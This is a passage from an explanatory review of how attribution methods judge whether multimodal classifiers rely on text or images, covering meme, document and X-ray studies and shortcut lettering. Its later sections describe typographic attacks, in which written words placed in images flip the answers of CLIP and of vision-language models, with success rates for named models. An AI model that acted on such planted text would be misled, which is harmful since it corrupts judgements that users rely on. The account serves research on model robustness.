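Under the simple rules, most methods averaged above 0.5, with the exception of the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, deconvolution and guided backpropagation. But adding an irrelevant object lowered the relevant object's share with every method, even though the network's rule stayed the same. One version of DeepLIFT, which traces differences from a baseline back through the network, was the only method to succeed in every group under both simple rules. Integrated gradients was among the better methods, but in one example it made the large box look like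 the most important object for the network that used only the letter. An auditor relying on that map would have wrongly rejected the claim that the network used only the letter.

The results were worse under the complex rules. Most averages fell below 0.5. Only a version of LRP succeeded in every group under a complex rule, and it did so only under the rule that needs both boxes.

Under one of the complex rules, the small box determines the label if the large box is present, and the letter determines it if the large box is absent. An image with a large box and the letter B but no small box therefore has the label 0. Removing the letter leaves the label at 0, but removing the large box changes it to 1. The network made essentially no mistakes on any of these three kinds of image, so for the original image the large box mattered and the letter didn't. Yet most methods gave the letter more attribution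 than the large box, so an auditor would have concluded that the network was relying on the text when it was ignoring it. Of the 15 methods and variants, 13 had their lowest score under this rule on images like the original, and all the scores were below 0.5.

This network resembles the "fallback" classifier with the roles reversed, since it uses the letter only when the large box is missing. Methods that compare the image with a black baseline may assign importance to the letter because of the effect it would have without the box. Kim and colleagues count this as an error because they mark an object as relevant only if it matters in the image at hand. Some methods may therefore score low because they measure something else, not because they measure it badly. Even so, an auditor can't tell from the map whether the letter matters now or would matter only if the box were gone.

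The team repeated the experiment with two larger network designs and found the same decline from simple to complex rules. Adversarial training improved the plain gradient and SmoothGrad under the simple rules, consistent with Shah and colleagues' findings, but every method still did worse under the complex ones. When photographs of baseball stadiums replaced the black background, every method scored far below 0.5 in some groups, even under the simple rules. Memes and X-rays also have busy backgrounds, so the results on black backgrounds probably overstate how well the methods would work on them.

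### What the impossibility theorem rules out

The failures described so far come from particular networks and toy examples, but Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a large class of methods has no general guarantee against such failures. The theorem applies to methods that satisfy completeness and linearity. Completeness, as defined earlier, means that the scores add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output. Linearity means that if a model's output is the sum of separate contributions from its features, each feature gets the score it would have got on its own. Integrated gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, the standard software for Shapley values.

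The theorem also requires a class of models rich enough to include ones that behave in any given way near the tested input and quite differently further away. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition. The baseline must also lie outside the range of changes the auditor is asking about. For small changes it nearly always does, because the usual baseline is an all-black image or something similarly far from the input.

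An additive model shows why the theorem holds. Suppose the output is g(t) + h(v), where t describes the text and v is the brightness of one patch of the picture. By linearity, the patch gets the score it would get from h alone, and by completeness that score is

h(v) − h(b)

So the score depends on h at only two points, the actual brightness and the baseline. Suppose the actual brightness is 0.8 and the baseline is 0. These three versions of h show what the score can miss:

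| Shape of h | Score of the patch | Effect of brightening the patch from 0.8 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 everywhere | 0 | None |
| 0 at brightness 0 and at 0.8, but rising steeply around 0.8 | 0 | Output rises by 1 |
| 0 at brightness 0, and 1 everywhere from 0.7 to 0.9 | 1 | None |

A score of zero is compatible with either no effect or a large one, and a score of 1 is compatible with no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any score and any behaviour near the input, some model in the class has both.

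Suppose an auditor uses the attribution score to test whether a model's output is sensitive to a feature. If the test has to work for every model in the class, the detection rate it can guarantee is no higher than its worst false-alarm rate, which is no better than tossing a coin. This result applies to checking whether a model is sensitive to a watermark on an X-ray, and it holds for groups of features as well as single ones.

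People do draw conclusions that the theorem calls into question. Bilodeau and colleagues cite Ruishan Liu and colleagues (2021), who computed Shapley values for the rules on which patients can join a cancer trial. Liu's team interpreted values close to zero as a sign that a rule had no effect on the trial's measure of survival.

The theorem rules out a guarantee based on the map alone. It doesn't imply that every map is wrong, or that a particular network behaves like the counterexamples. An auditor with more information about the model may do better, and for a purely linear model these methods recover the behaviour exactly. The plain gradient isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. It reliably detects sensitivity to sufficiently small changes, but replacing a photograph is not a small change.

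Attribution scores can also mislead on simple models and trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues studied one-feature models of the form axⁿ − x, with a chosen at random. Under the conditions they set, the sign of a complete and linear score disagreed with the direction of the model's response at least a quarter of the time. They also trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, and tested whether the size of a feature's score predicted how strongly the output responded to changes in that feature. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did clearly better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on images.

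Those image results cover single pixels, ten per image, changed by up to 10% of a pixel's range. A whole photograph is a much larger feature and might be easier to assess. But the argument still applies when the auditor asks about swapping photographs. In an additive model, the score compares the photograph with the baseline, so it doesn't show what the output would be for a third photograph. If the auditor asks only what happens when the baseline replaces the photograph, an additive model's score is exactly right, and the remaining danger is interaction, as in the toy classifiers.

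A caption and a photograph often carry the same information, so equally accurate classifiers may differ in which they use more. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that in such cases no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. ("Complete" here refers to ranking the features, not to scores adding up.) If one classifier uses the caption more and another uses the photograph more, a ranking that is faithful to both has to change between them, so it can't be stable. An auditor who finds that one version of a classifier ignores the picture therefore has to check again after retraining.

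Running the model on changed inputs avoids the impossibility theorem, because the auditor no longer has to infer the output from a summary. If two classifiers have the same map but respond differently to a new photograph, giving them that photograph reveals the difference. Bilodeau and colleagues work out how many runs this takes in the worst case. Suppose the output can change by at most L times the change in a feature, and the auditor wants to detect any response of at least ε to changes of up to δ. With n randomly chosen changes to one feature, the test never gives a false alarm, and it detects a real response with a probability of at least

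1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

For L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs are enough for a detection rate of 92%. For a watermark of ten pixels, the same settings require roughly 20,000 runs to exceed 90%, and the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Nobody can test every possible change to a photograph this way, so the auditor has to test a smaller set, such as swapping in other photographs from the data.

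## Why do attribution methods disagree about which modality a classifier uses?

Attribution methods disagree because the share of importance they assign to text depends not only on the classifier but also on how many features each input has, how the software puts scores for words and pixels on a common scale, what replaces a missing input, and which input they credit for effects that need both. For one document classifier, an attention-based method assigned up to 80% of the importance to the image, while integrated gradients assigned most of it to the text.

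### Opposite results on hateful memes

Facebook's researchers built the Hateful Memes dataset so that a classifier would need both the caption and the photograph. According to *The Hateful Memes Challenge*, they started with more than a million images from social media and removed memes with slurs, because a slur is hateful regardless of the photograph. Annotators rebuilt the remaining memes by placing the captions over similar stock photographs. For each hateful meme, they looked for benign confounders, which are minimal replacements for the photograph or caption that make the meme harmless. In the skunk example, one confounder replaces the skunk with roses and another replaces the caption with a plain fact about skunks.

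In the test set, 40% of the memes are hateful only because of the combination of photograph and caption, and 10% are hateful because of one input alone. Another 20% are harmless memes with a replaced photograph, 20% are harmless memes with a replaced caption, and 10% are unrelated harmless memes. If each meme with a replaced photograph has its own hateful partner with the same caption in the test set, a classifier that uses only the captions gets at least one of each pair wrong, so its accuracy can't exceed 80%. The text-only classifier in the original tests reached 63%, and trained annotators reached 85%.

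Hee and colleagues used this dataset to study two versions each of ViLBERT and VisualBERT. The models received the words of the caption and 100 regions that an object detector cut out of each photograph. For 500 memes, the team computed the gradients, normalised them and added them up for each input. VisualBERT's average total was 7.7 for the image and 3.0 for the text, a text share of 28%. The text shares for the other three models were between 33% and 44%.

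Cuo and colleagues (2022), whom Aggarwal and colleagues cite, also used a gradient-based method and found that the image was twice as important as the text in memes about Covid-19. Aggarwal and colleagues used Shapley values and put the text's share of importance at 83%. Their result is closer to the wider literature, in which vision-language models commonly rely more on language, according to *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025).

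The two meme studies don't strictly contradict each other, because they examined different classifiers. VisualBERT processes words and image regions together from its first layer. Aggarwal and colleagues' classifier processes the caption and the photograph separately and combines the results only at the end. In Facebook's original tests, a design similar to theirs had an AUROC of 0.68, slightly below the text-only classifier's 0.69, while VisualBERT reached 0.74. VisualBERT therefore quite plausibly makes more use of the photograph. Aggarwal and colleagues also trained a VisualBERT classifier, but they computed Shapley values only for the one that processes the caption and photograph separately, so nobody knows what their method would show for VisualBERT.

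### How the two teams added up their scores

Hee and colleagues suggest that the image may have scored higher in total because it had more features. Each photograph had 100 regions, while the captions averaged 14 words. Dividing VisualBERT's totals by these numbers gives about 0.21 per word and 0.08 per region, so the average word scored nearly three times as high as the average region.

The normalisation may be a bigger problem. The paper says the team normalised the gradients "by their magnitude" to put text and image on the same scale. If this means they divided each input's gradients by the square root of the sum of their squares, the total for an input with n features can't exceed √n, which is 10 for 100 regions and about 3.7 for 14 words. A caption with a gradient of 1 on every word would get 3.7, and a photograph with a gradient of 0.001 on every region would get 10. The totals would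 measure how evenly the gradients are spread over each input, not which input has the larger ones.

The published figures are consistent with this reading. The text totals for all four models are between 3.0 and 3.2, not far below the limit, and no image total exceeds 10. If this reading is right, the higher image totals are not evidence that the models relied more on the photograph.

*Tracing the Evidence* (2026) treats the scale of the scores as a general problem in vision-language models and reports that carrying signals directly from one modality to the other biases the result. Its method measures how much each word or image patch contributes beyond the average for its modality, then calibrates the text and image scores before ranking them together. Comparing with the average should remove differences that come only from a modality's typical signal. But it may also remove a real effect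 if every word contributes equally, because no word then exceeds the average.

Feature counts can't explain Aggarwal and colleagues' figure of 83%. They set the number of image patches to the smallest square number that is at least the number of text tokens, so a 14-token caption gets 16 patches. Patches therefore make up at least half of the features, which if anything favours the image.

The signs of the scores could matter, though. The team based its calculation on MM-SHAP, which adds up absolute values, but the team's published algorithm adds up signed values, so positive and negative scores within the photograph can cancel.

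Signed totals might also explain an odd result in the same study. The text share fell from 83% to 52% when the team trained the classifier on captions that also included a machine-written description of the photograph. The drop is surprising because the text now contained information about the picture as well. The team's explanation is that the classifier links the description to the photograph and so pays more attention to the photograph. But signed totals could lower the text share even if the photograph's contribution stayed the same. Suppose the caption contributes +8 and the photograph +2, so the text share is 80%. If a bland description then contributes −5, the text's total drops to 3 and its share to 60%. With absolute values, the share would have risen to 87%.

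Aggarwal and colleagues tested their conclusion with their picture and caption swaps, whereas Hee and colleagues did not change any memes to check theirs. If the picture-swap test sets consisted of each hateful meme and its harmless counterpart, a classifier that ignored the photograph would give both the same label and get exactly half of them right. Its macro-F1 would then be between .33 and .50. The versions trained on Facebook's memes (.43) and on Covid-19 and election memes (.42) fall in this range, but the version trained on misogynistic memes scored only .17. Either the sets had a different composition, or the new photographs changed some of that version's labels in the wrong direction, which would mean it was using the photograph.

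An average can also hide memes that a model classifies mainly from the text. Hee and colleagues found that the image contributed more on average, but in their study VisualBERT wrongly classified a harmless meme about goat meat in Islamic countries as hateful. The word "Islamic" had little connection to any image region in the model's attention weights, and the researchers suspect that the bias came from the text alone.

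### When the image includes the caption

Recent results for classifiers given only text or only images also conflict. In *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection*, text-only classifiers did better than image-only ones on Facebook's memes and on ArMeme, a propaganda detection dataset where the average macro-F1 was .48 for text and .27 for images. But *Unpacking Hateful Memes* (2025) reports that CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, did much better on hateful memes with images alone than with text alone.

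The likely reason is that the captions are part of the images and CLIP can read them to some extent, which is also the explanation *Unpacking Hateful Memes* gives. An image-only version of CLIP therefore receives both the photograph and the caption, so a high image share wouldn't show that it uses the photograph.

The reverse can happen when a classifier receives information about the photograph as words. *TRACE* (Koushik, Treharne and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that identifies objects in a meme and has vision-language models write descriptions of the scene. A small network picks the most relevant description, and a classifier uses it together with the image. The system classified 80.7% of Facebook's test memes correctly, slightly above the 80% limit for a classifier that uses only the captions. If the assumption behind that limit holds, the system must have used something besides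 the captions. But a high text share wouldn't show that the classifier ignored the picture, because the text describes the picture.

The descriptions can also lose information. The system missed a hateful meme that implied violence, and Koushik and colleagues think this happened because the first stage did not consistently detect some small guns. Better detection of the guns might have changed the classification through the text. An attribution method that treats the description and the image as separate inputs would then attribute the change to "text".

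### One document classifier, three answers

Saifullah and colleagues applied several methods to the same classifier, so differences between models can't explain why the results diverged. They trained LayoutLMv3, which uses the words, their layout and an image of the page, on RVL-CDIP, a collection of scanned documents in 16 classes such as letters, budgets and scientific publications. The model classified 94% of the test documents correctly. They computed attribution maps for 1,000 of these documents, selected the top 10% of the features in each map and counted how many belonged to each input.

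The three methods that did best in the team's overall evaluation differed on which modality mattered most. Raw attention, which uses the model's attention weights as scores, gave the image a share of up to 80%. Occlusion also gave the largest share to the image, with moderate shares for the text and the layout. Integrated gradients gave the largest share to the text and a moderate share to the layout.

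Attention probably gives the image a high share partly because it scores fewer text features. LayoutLMv3's attention weights apply only to words and image patches, while the other two methods give every word three scores, for its content, its place in the reading order and its position on the page. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 196 patches of 16 by 16. On a page with 250 words, patches make up 196 of 446 features (44%) for attention, but only 196 of 946 (21%) for the other methods. Even if the scores were random, attention would therefore give the image about twice as large a share as the other methods would.

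Counting the top features also ignores how large their scores are. Suppose the top 10% consists of one word with a score of 100 and nine image patches with a score of 1 each. The image's share is then 90% by count, although the word has 92% of the attribution among those ten features.

Neither point explains the difference between occlusion and integrated gradients, because both methods scored the same features and used the same baselines. Occlusion tests a document that is complete except for one small part. Integrated gradients measures how the classifier's score rises as the document fades in from the baseline. If the classifier is almost certain about the complete document, most of that rise happens while the words and the page are still partly faded. The two methods may therefore be measuring the classifier's behaviour on quite different inputs.

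Opposite signs may also increase the text's share. In one budget document, integrated gradients gave some words strongly positive scores for their content and negative scores for their positions. Some of these scores almost completely cancelled when the team added them up for each word. But the count of top features treats a word's content and position as separate features, and both can have large scores.

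The baseline for the image could distort the results in the other direction. The team replaced covered patches with the corresponding part of an average image. For scanned pages, this is presumably a pale blur, so covering a white margin adds a faint grey mark instead of removing information. Occlusion could then make the classifier appear to use white space when it was reacting to the mark. This can't fully explain the importance of the page image, though, because attention weights need no baseline and were even more concentrated on the image.

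The methods agreed better when the image hardly mattered, as in two other tasks where LayoutLMv3 labelled individual words on receipts and forms. Occlusion and integrated gradients both gave the image a negligible share and split the rest fairly evenly between the words, their order and their positions. Attention still gave the image a moderate share on the receipts. Saifullah and colleagues suggest that models for such tasks could leave out the image to save computation. Training a version without the image and comparing the accuracy would test this directly.

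They recommend occlusion as the most reliable method. It ranked best in tests of faithfulness, most of which replace features with a baseline and check whether the output changes as the map predicts. But occlusion calculates its scores in much the same way, by replacing features with the same baseline and measuring the change in output, so the tests may favour it. Attention came second in these tests, and integrated gradients was also among the top four. Methods that do well in these tests can therefore still disagree about which input matters most.

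KernelSHAP did poorly, which matters for Shapley-based text shares in general. Saifullah and colleagues used 200 samples per explanation for documents with hundreds or thousands of features. They say this is too few for reliable estimates, but that taking enough samples would be impractical.

### Classifiers with a known answer

When two methods disagree about a meme or a document, the correct answer is usually unknown. Hasić and colleagues avoided this problem by using two classifiers, one that names a coloured digit in a picture and one that names a number in a text record. Because the digit and the number are independent, neither input helps with the other's task. Both classifiers use Gemma 3, a vision-language model from Google, with a small network on top. The picture classifier was 95% accurate, and the text classifier was 100% accurate.

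The team compared existing methods with its own, counterfactual modality attribution, which uses edited inputs as the baseline. It works as follows:

1. Two generative models, one for images and one for text, propose plausible edits to the input.
2. The search favours edits that lower the classifier's score for the original class.
3. An edited pair of image and text counts as a counterfactual if the predicted class changes and the new class persists after the software adds a little noise to the image and reconstructs it.
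4. The software keeps one or more counterfactuals that are close to the original, and runs the classifier on all four combinations of original and edited image and text.
5. The text, picture and interaction terms follow from these four scores, as in InterSHAP, and the software averages them over the counterfactuals.

The method needs only the classifier's scores, so it also works on commercial models that provide probabilities for their answers. The table shows the average share for the image and how often each method ranked the right input first, with 100 inputs per classifier.

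| Method | Picture task: image share | Picture task: right input first | Text task: image share | Text task: right input first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient | 84% | 94% | 77% | 12% |
| KernelSHAP | 63% | 99.7% | 52% | 40% |
| MM-SHAP | 45% | 28% | 35% | 97% |
| InterSHAP | 91% | 100% | 2% | 100% |
| Counterfactual modality attribution | 88% | 100% | 5% | 100% |

Input times gradient gave the image most of the attribution even when the classifier only had to read a number in the text. It was right in 94% of cases on the picture task, so an auditor who had tried it only on that task would have had no reason to distrust it. MM-SHAP was biased toward the text and did well only on the text task.

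A perfect measure would change from 100% on the picture task to 0% on the text task. Input times gradient changed by only 7 percentage points and MM-SHAP by 10, so most of what they measured depended little on which input the task required. Input times gradient probably changed so little because an image contains far more numbers than a short text record, and many small scores can add up to a large total. For MM-SHAP, the cause may be errors in the estimated Shapley values. These errors no longer cancel when the software takes absolute values, so even features with no effect add to the total for their input.

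With either method, however, an auditor who compared the two classifiers' average image shares would have correctly identified which one used the image more. Treating 50% as the dividing line is a mistake, because the neutral value for input times gradient on these inputs seems to be about 80%. This is another reason to compute the same measure for a classifier with known behaviour, as with the comparison model for watermarks.

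InterSHAP and the counterfactual method avoid the problem of feature counts because both treat each modality as a single unit. InterSHAP identified the dominant modality just as well with an ordinary baseline, so the counterfactual edits were not necessary for this.

Even these two methods didn't give the text 100% on the text task. InterSHAP left 8% for the image and the interaction, and the counterfactual method left 12%. The classifier's scores may have depended slightly on the image even though the task didn't require it, or the methods may have been slightly inaccurate. So an auditor can't treat a text share of 92% as proof that a classifier uses the image, or a somewhat higher share as proof that it doesn't.

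The evidence is limited to small, synthetic tasks, and the team was testing its own method. Favouritism is a less serious concern because InterSHAP, which other researchers developed, did equally well. A more important limitation is that the digit and the number are unrelated, whereas captions and photographs usually overlap in content or change each other's meaning. The search for counterfactuals may also treat the two inputs unequally. It uses the classifier's scores to propose and select text edits, but only to select image edits. Hasić and colleagues acknowledge that this can affect which edits the search finds.

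### Effects that need both inputs

The interaction was only 6% to 7% in these tests. In memes, it can determine the classification, and attribution methods can then disagree completely about which modality a classifier uses, even with the same features and baseline.

Take a caption that calls someone's relatives pigs, placed over a photograph of actual pigs. Suppose a classifier gives the caption alone a score of 3 for "hateful", and gives 0 to the photograph alone, to both together and to neither. It has correctly treated the meme as a benign confounder, since the photograph makes an apparent insult harmless. Three ways of measuring the contributions give three different text shares:

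| Measure | Text | Picture | Text share (absolute values) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of each input on its own | 3 | 0 | 100% |
| Shapley values | 1½ | −1½ | 50% |
| Occlusion of each input | 0 | −3 | 0% |

As with the earlier toy classifiers, all three figures are correct, but they measure different things. The −3 is the relevant figure for testing a claim of exclusive reliance, because it shows that removing the photograph raises the score by 3. An auditor who used the 100% in the first row instead would reach the wrong conclusion.

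Similar differences occur in practice when inputs carry the same information. *Towards a Robust Framework for Multimodal Hate Detection* (2025) tested classifiers of hateful videos and measured an F1 score of .79 with text alone, .80 with sound and pictures but no text, and .85 with all three. Text alone seems nearly sufficient, yet removing it lowers the score by only about 5 points. The researchers decided against a similar test for memes because understanding a meme requires both its text and its image.

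Hasić and colleagues found a large interaction between text and image when they tested a commercial model, Qwen3.8 Omni Flash, on 47 dermatology cases. Each case had a photograph, a written description and five possible answers. The interaction made up 28% to 38% of the total, depending on the length of the description. A method that reports only a text share and an image share has to assign the interaction to those two inputs, so the shares it reports depend on the rule it uses.

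In the same test, the text's share rose from 30% for the shortest descriptions to 53% for the longest, while the image's share fell from 42% to 16%. Hasić and colleagues conclude that the model relies more on text when the text contains more information. Their explanation seems reasonable, but the shift could also occur because a longer description gives the search more places to find an edit that changes the answer. With only about 16 cases in each group, the test can't separate the two explanations.

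### A hospital marker that counts as image

The same team also planted lettering as a shortcut in the X-rays of their second dataset, OpenI, which pairs chest X-rays with written reports. They trained a classifier to label 2,182 studies as normal or abnormal. In 6% of the studies, the X-ray had a burned-in hospital marker, "RVS", that indicated the label "abnormal". When the marker contradicted the other evidence, the classifier followed the marker 97% of the time.

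On X-rays without the marker, the counterfactual method gave 72% to the text and 19% to the image. On X-rays where the classifier followed the marker, it gave 16% to the text and 78% to the image. These shares are correct, because "text" here means the written report. But an auditor checking whether the classifier relied on lettering in the image could easily misread them, because the text share was lowest when lettering determined the classifier's output.

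The edits make the results easier to interpret. In one example, removing the marker changed the prediction from "abnormal" to "normal", while changing only the report had no effect. The edited areas also matched the marker closely, with an average overlap (the area common to both divided by the area covered by either) of .84, compared with .15 for the best of the other methods. Once an auditor knows where the marker is, they can treat it as a third input, separate from the report and the rest of the X-ray.

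Hasić and colleagues also used the shares to search for suspicious predictions, comparing each input's three terms with those of a reference group and flagging unusual combinations. At one threshold, the method flagged every X-ray on which the classifier followed the marker, with no false alarms, but they tested at most ten X-rays of each kind. Finding the right threshold for a new dataset could be difficult, and each explanation took 45 to 71 seconds on one graphics processor.

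The search also depends on the shortcut being rare. The software measures how far an input is from its 25th-nearest neighbour in the reference group, and the team included only four examples of each shortcut in that group. A tag on 20% of the images, like the one on the PASCAL VOC horses, would appear in about 40 of 200 reference inputs. Those inputs could all be close neighbours, and the method would then treat reliance on the tag as normal.

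## Is the classifier reading the words or reacting to the presence of lettering?

An attribution map shows which region of the image the classifier relies on, but not which property of that region it uses, so the map can't answer this question. If the map highlights a caption, the classifier may be reading the words, or it may have learned the look of one logo. It may also be reacting to any lettering, to lettering in a certain place, or to the dark band behind the letters.

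Suppose a meme has a one-word caption, a slur in white letters on a black band. One classifier flags the slur, another flags any white lettering, and a third flags any black band. All three output 1 for this meme and 0 if someone replaces the captioned band with the photograph underneath. Occlusion and Shapley values therefore give the caption region a score of 1 and the picture 0 for all three.

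A finer map might put the third classifier's attribution on the plain parts of the band, which would set it apart from the other two. But it can't distinguish the first two from each other, because the same pixels spell the slur and make up the lettering. Longer captions don't necessarily help, because if any lettering is enough to trigger the classifier, occluding one word at a time gives every word a score of zero, as it did for the photograph with two hate symbols.

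This ambiguity also affects the claim of exclusive reliance, which requires the output to depend on the text. The classifier that flags any white lettering gives every white caption the same score. An auditor who only swapped one white caption for another would conclude that it ignores the text, so the replacements have to include an image with no lettering.

### Erasing letters from "BAND-AID"

Yi, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers*, studied VGG19, a network trained on ImageNet photographs. Their method is a form of occlusion. It replaces patches of 8 by 8 pixels with plausible content that a second network generates from the surroundings, and scores each patch as

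log [ p(class | image) / p(class | image without the patch) ]

A positive score means the patch supports the class. In several images that VGG19 classified as "Band Aid", the maps highlighted the red "BAND-AID" lettering. In images classified as "police van", they highlighted the word "POLICE". The training images for these classes contained the same words.

Yi and colleagues then erased the letters of "BAND-AID" one at a time. Removing a couple of them sharply lowered the class probability, so the network was responding to the lettering. Because the lettering looks similar from image to image, they think the network had probably learned a low-level visual pattern rather than how to read.

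Their caution seems right, since a network that reads and a network that matches a logo would both become less confident as letters disappear. The act of erasing can also lower the score by itself. In another of their examples, VGG19 classified a photograph of a bird as a ptarmigan with a probability of .44. Replacing part of the background with random values lowered this to .16, while doing the same to the bird lowered it to .19. Changing the background with the more realistic replacement made no notable difference.

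Changing the typeface or changing the word would have been more informative than erasing letters. If the network recognizes the word, "BAND-AID" in an unfamiliar typeface should still raise the probability. If it matches a visual pattern, a different word in the same red typeface might also raise it.

### A neuron that responds to any text

Some networks contain units that respond to lettering in general. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, found one in a network designed to be easier to explain. An ordinary neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds up the results. A B-cos neuron, whose weight vector w has length 1, scales that sum by how closely the input x matches the direction of the weights:

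output = (w · x) · |cos(x, w)|^(B − 1)

With B above 1, the neuron responds strongly only to inputs that resemble its weights. For any image, the whole network is then equivalent to multiplying the image by a single matrix, so researchers can calculate exactly how much each pixel contributes to any neuron.

Böhle and colleagues inspected the 500 images that most activated neuron 341 in a B-cos network trained on ImageNet. They found that the neuron consistently responded to text, either in the scene or laid over the image, such as a watermark. They also report that the distribution of these images across classes was highly skewed, so the presence of text is a useful clue to the class, whatever the text says. The images came from only a fraction of the classes, but that alone isn't surprising, because 500 images drawn at random from 1,000 equally common classes would cover only about 390 of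 them.

The inspection doesn't show how much the network relies on this clue. A network can detect a feature but give it little weight in the final scores. For example, one network could still recognise safes after researchers switched off its watermark filters. Switching off neuron 341 and measuring the class scores would test this.

### Do meme detectors just look for a caption?

A program that separates memes from ordinary images has an obvious shortcut, which is to detect text, since memes usually have captions. In *MemeTector*, Koutlis, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2022) controlled how often the ordinary images contained text. They combined 9,984 of Facebook's memes with an equal number of non-memes from three sources: photographs from the web with text, photographs from the web without text, and the largest text-free rectangle cut from each meme. They trained and tested their network on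 13 mixtures of these sources, which gives 169 combinations of training and test mixtures.

Accuracy ranged from 89.0% to 97.8%. The lowest figure came from a network trained with only text-free cuttings as non-memes and tested on photographs that all contained text. A detector that labeled every image with lettering a meme would have scored only 50% on that test, so even a network trained without any non-memes containing text had learned something more specific than the presence of lettering. However, the team counted a photograph as containing text if a text detector found a single instance, which may sometimes have been too small for the network to detect.

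Accuracy on the same test rose to 95.5% when one-third of the training non-memes were cuttings and two-thirds were photographs with text. Varying the lettering in the training data therefore made the detector more reliable, although it may still have depended on a particular style of lettering.

The attention weights of Koutlis and colleagues' meme detector suggest that it reacted to the look of the lettering rather than reading the words. On memes, the weights were concentrated on a few scattered pieces of the caption, with very little on the background. Koutlis and colleagues infer that the shape of the letters is enough to identify a meme, and they presume that typeface and position kept the network from mistaking photographs with prominent text for memes. Attention weights are weak evidence, but the network's mistakes on images from Twitter, where its accuracy was 73%, are consistent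 with this explanation. It labelled some ordinary images with caption-like text at the top as memes, and it missed a meme with an unusual typeface.

A classifier can use the presence of lettering as a shortcut only if lettering is more common in one class than in the other. Research on meme detection generally assumes that every input contains some text, according to *Cluster-based Deep Ensemble Learning for Emotion Classification in Internet Memes* (2023). If every input contains text, its presence can't help distinguish the classes, but its typeface and position still can.

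### Written labels that override the object

Some models do respond to the specific words in an image. In 2021, Goh and colleagues at OpenAI found that sticking a paper label on an apple could make CLIP favour another object named on the label. They also found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, unlike neuron 341, which responds to any text.

Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, tested spelling and meaning separately. In the first test, CLIP had to match images of strings on a white background to the correct string out of 20,000. It was right for 76% of real words and 62% of random letter sequences, so it can tell spellings apart even when they mean nothing. In the second, it had to match photographs with images of the written class names, and it was right 11% to 16% of the time, far above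 chance. CLIP therefore connects writing with what the words mean, though less reliably.

In the same study, writing random strings, half of them nonsense, on ImageNet photographs reduced CLIP's accuracy from 57% to 33%. The team then trained a filter to remove spelling from CLIP's internal representation. With the filter, accuracy was 50% on clean photographs and 41% on those with text. The gap shrank from 24 points to about 10, which suggests that CLIP's response to the letters did more damage than the loss of the pixels they covered.

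The exact word also matters. Lemesle, Sawayama and colleagues (2022), in *Language-biased image classification*, wrote each of 150 words across the middle of 274 photographs. When the written word was one of CLIP's possible labels, CLIP changed its answer for 93% of images if the labels were broad categories, such as "animal", and 74% if they were specific ones, such as "dog". When the labels were broad and the written word was specific, or the reverse, it changed its answer only 28% to 41% of the time. Some of the new answers were related to the written word, which suggests that CLIP responded to its meaning, but large red letters could also change an answer regardless of what they spell.

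Later models vary widely. Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025), in *SCAM*, photographed objects next to sticky notes naming something else, such as a clock beside a note with "taxi" written on it. The models had to choose between the object and the written word. For comparison, the team painted over the writing in the note's own colour. With the blank notes, most models were right 97% to 99% of the time, so the notes alone caused few errors. With the writing, accuracy fell by an average of 26 percentage points across 99 models of CLIP's general type. One of the original CLIP models fell to 37%. A model that detected the lettering but couldn't read it should have scored at least 50%, the rate expected from guessing, so this model must have identified many of the words.

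Models that generate text lost between 3 and 59 points, with GPT-4o losing 3 and Claude Sonnet 4 losing 8. But newer models are still susceptible when the task is harder. In *Typographic Attack Against VLM-based AI-generated Image Detection*, Lee, Kim and Lee (2026) added either two random words or the name of the wrong class to images, then asked models whether the images were real or AI-generated. Random words reversed 1% to 9% of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5's correct verdicts. The name of the wrong class reversed 19% to 61%, although it was shorter and covered less of the image. For these two models, the meaning of the text clearly mattered more than its presence.

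A specialised detector called Ivy-xDetector behaved differently. On one set of images, random words changed its verdict from "fake" to "real" 21% of the time, compared with 34% for the word for "real". They almost never changed "real" to "fake". When Lee and colleagues added random words to real images that the detector had wrongly labelled fake, it corrected 74% of its mistakes. It seems to have treated any lettering as a sign that an image is real. On a second set of images, random words changed only 4% of its verdicts to "real", so the strength of this tendency depends on the data.

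The two studies also appear to disagree about whether larger models are more robust. Westerhoff and colleagues found that models with larger language components were generally less affected by the sticky notes. Lee and colleagues compared three sizes of one model and found that the smallest was usually the least affected by misleading text. The tasks may explain the difference, since a clock is easy to recognise without reading the note, whereas a written claim about where an image came from may seem relevant when the picture itself is inconclusive. A model can also read a claim and reject it, as in one of Lee and colleagues' examples, where a model accepted text suggesting that an image was AI-generated but rejected text suggesting that it was authentic.

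### Edits that separate the explanations

An auditor can find out which property of the lettering matters by changing one at a time and measuring the score again. Each edit below keeps the other properties as constant as possible.

| Edit | If the score stays the same | If the score changes |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsense words of the same length | Lettering in this style is enough | The particular words or letter shapes matter |
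| Shuffled letters | The letters matter more than their order, or any lettering is enough | The spelling or the shape of the whole word matters |
| Translation into another script | The meaning matters, or any lettering is enough | The letter shapes matter, or the model can't read the script |
| A synonym | The meaning matters, or any lettering is enough | The exact word or its appearance matters |
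| An empty box | The box is enough | The lettering matters |
| A moved caption | The position doesn't matter | The position matters, or the caption now covers something important |

Several of these results are ambiguous unless they are combined. If replacing the text with nonsense words changes the score but replacing it with a synonym doesn't, the classifier is probably using the meaning. If neither changes the score, the classifier responds to any lettering. If both change it, the classifier probably depends on a particular word or its appearance, as Yi and colleagues suspected for "BAND-AID". The auditor can distinguish these two by writing the same word in another typeface.

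The edits can also show how much each property contributes. With f as the output score, the total effect of a caption splits into three parts:

f(caption) − f(no caption) = [f(caption) − f(nonsense)] + [f(nonsense) − f(empty box)] + [f(empty box) − f(no caption)]

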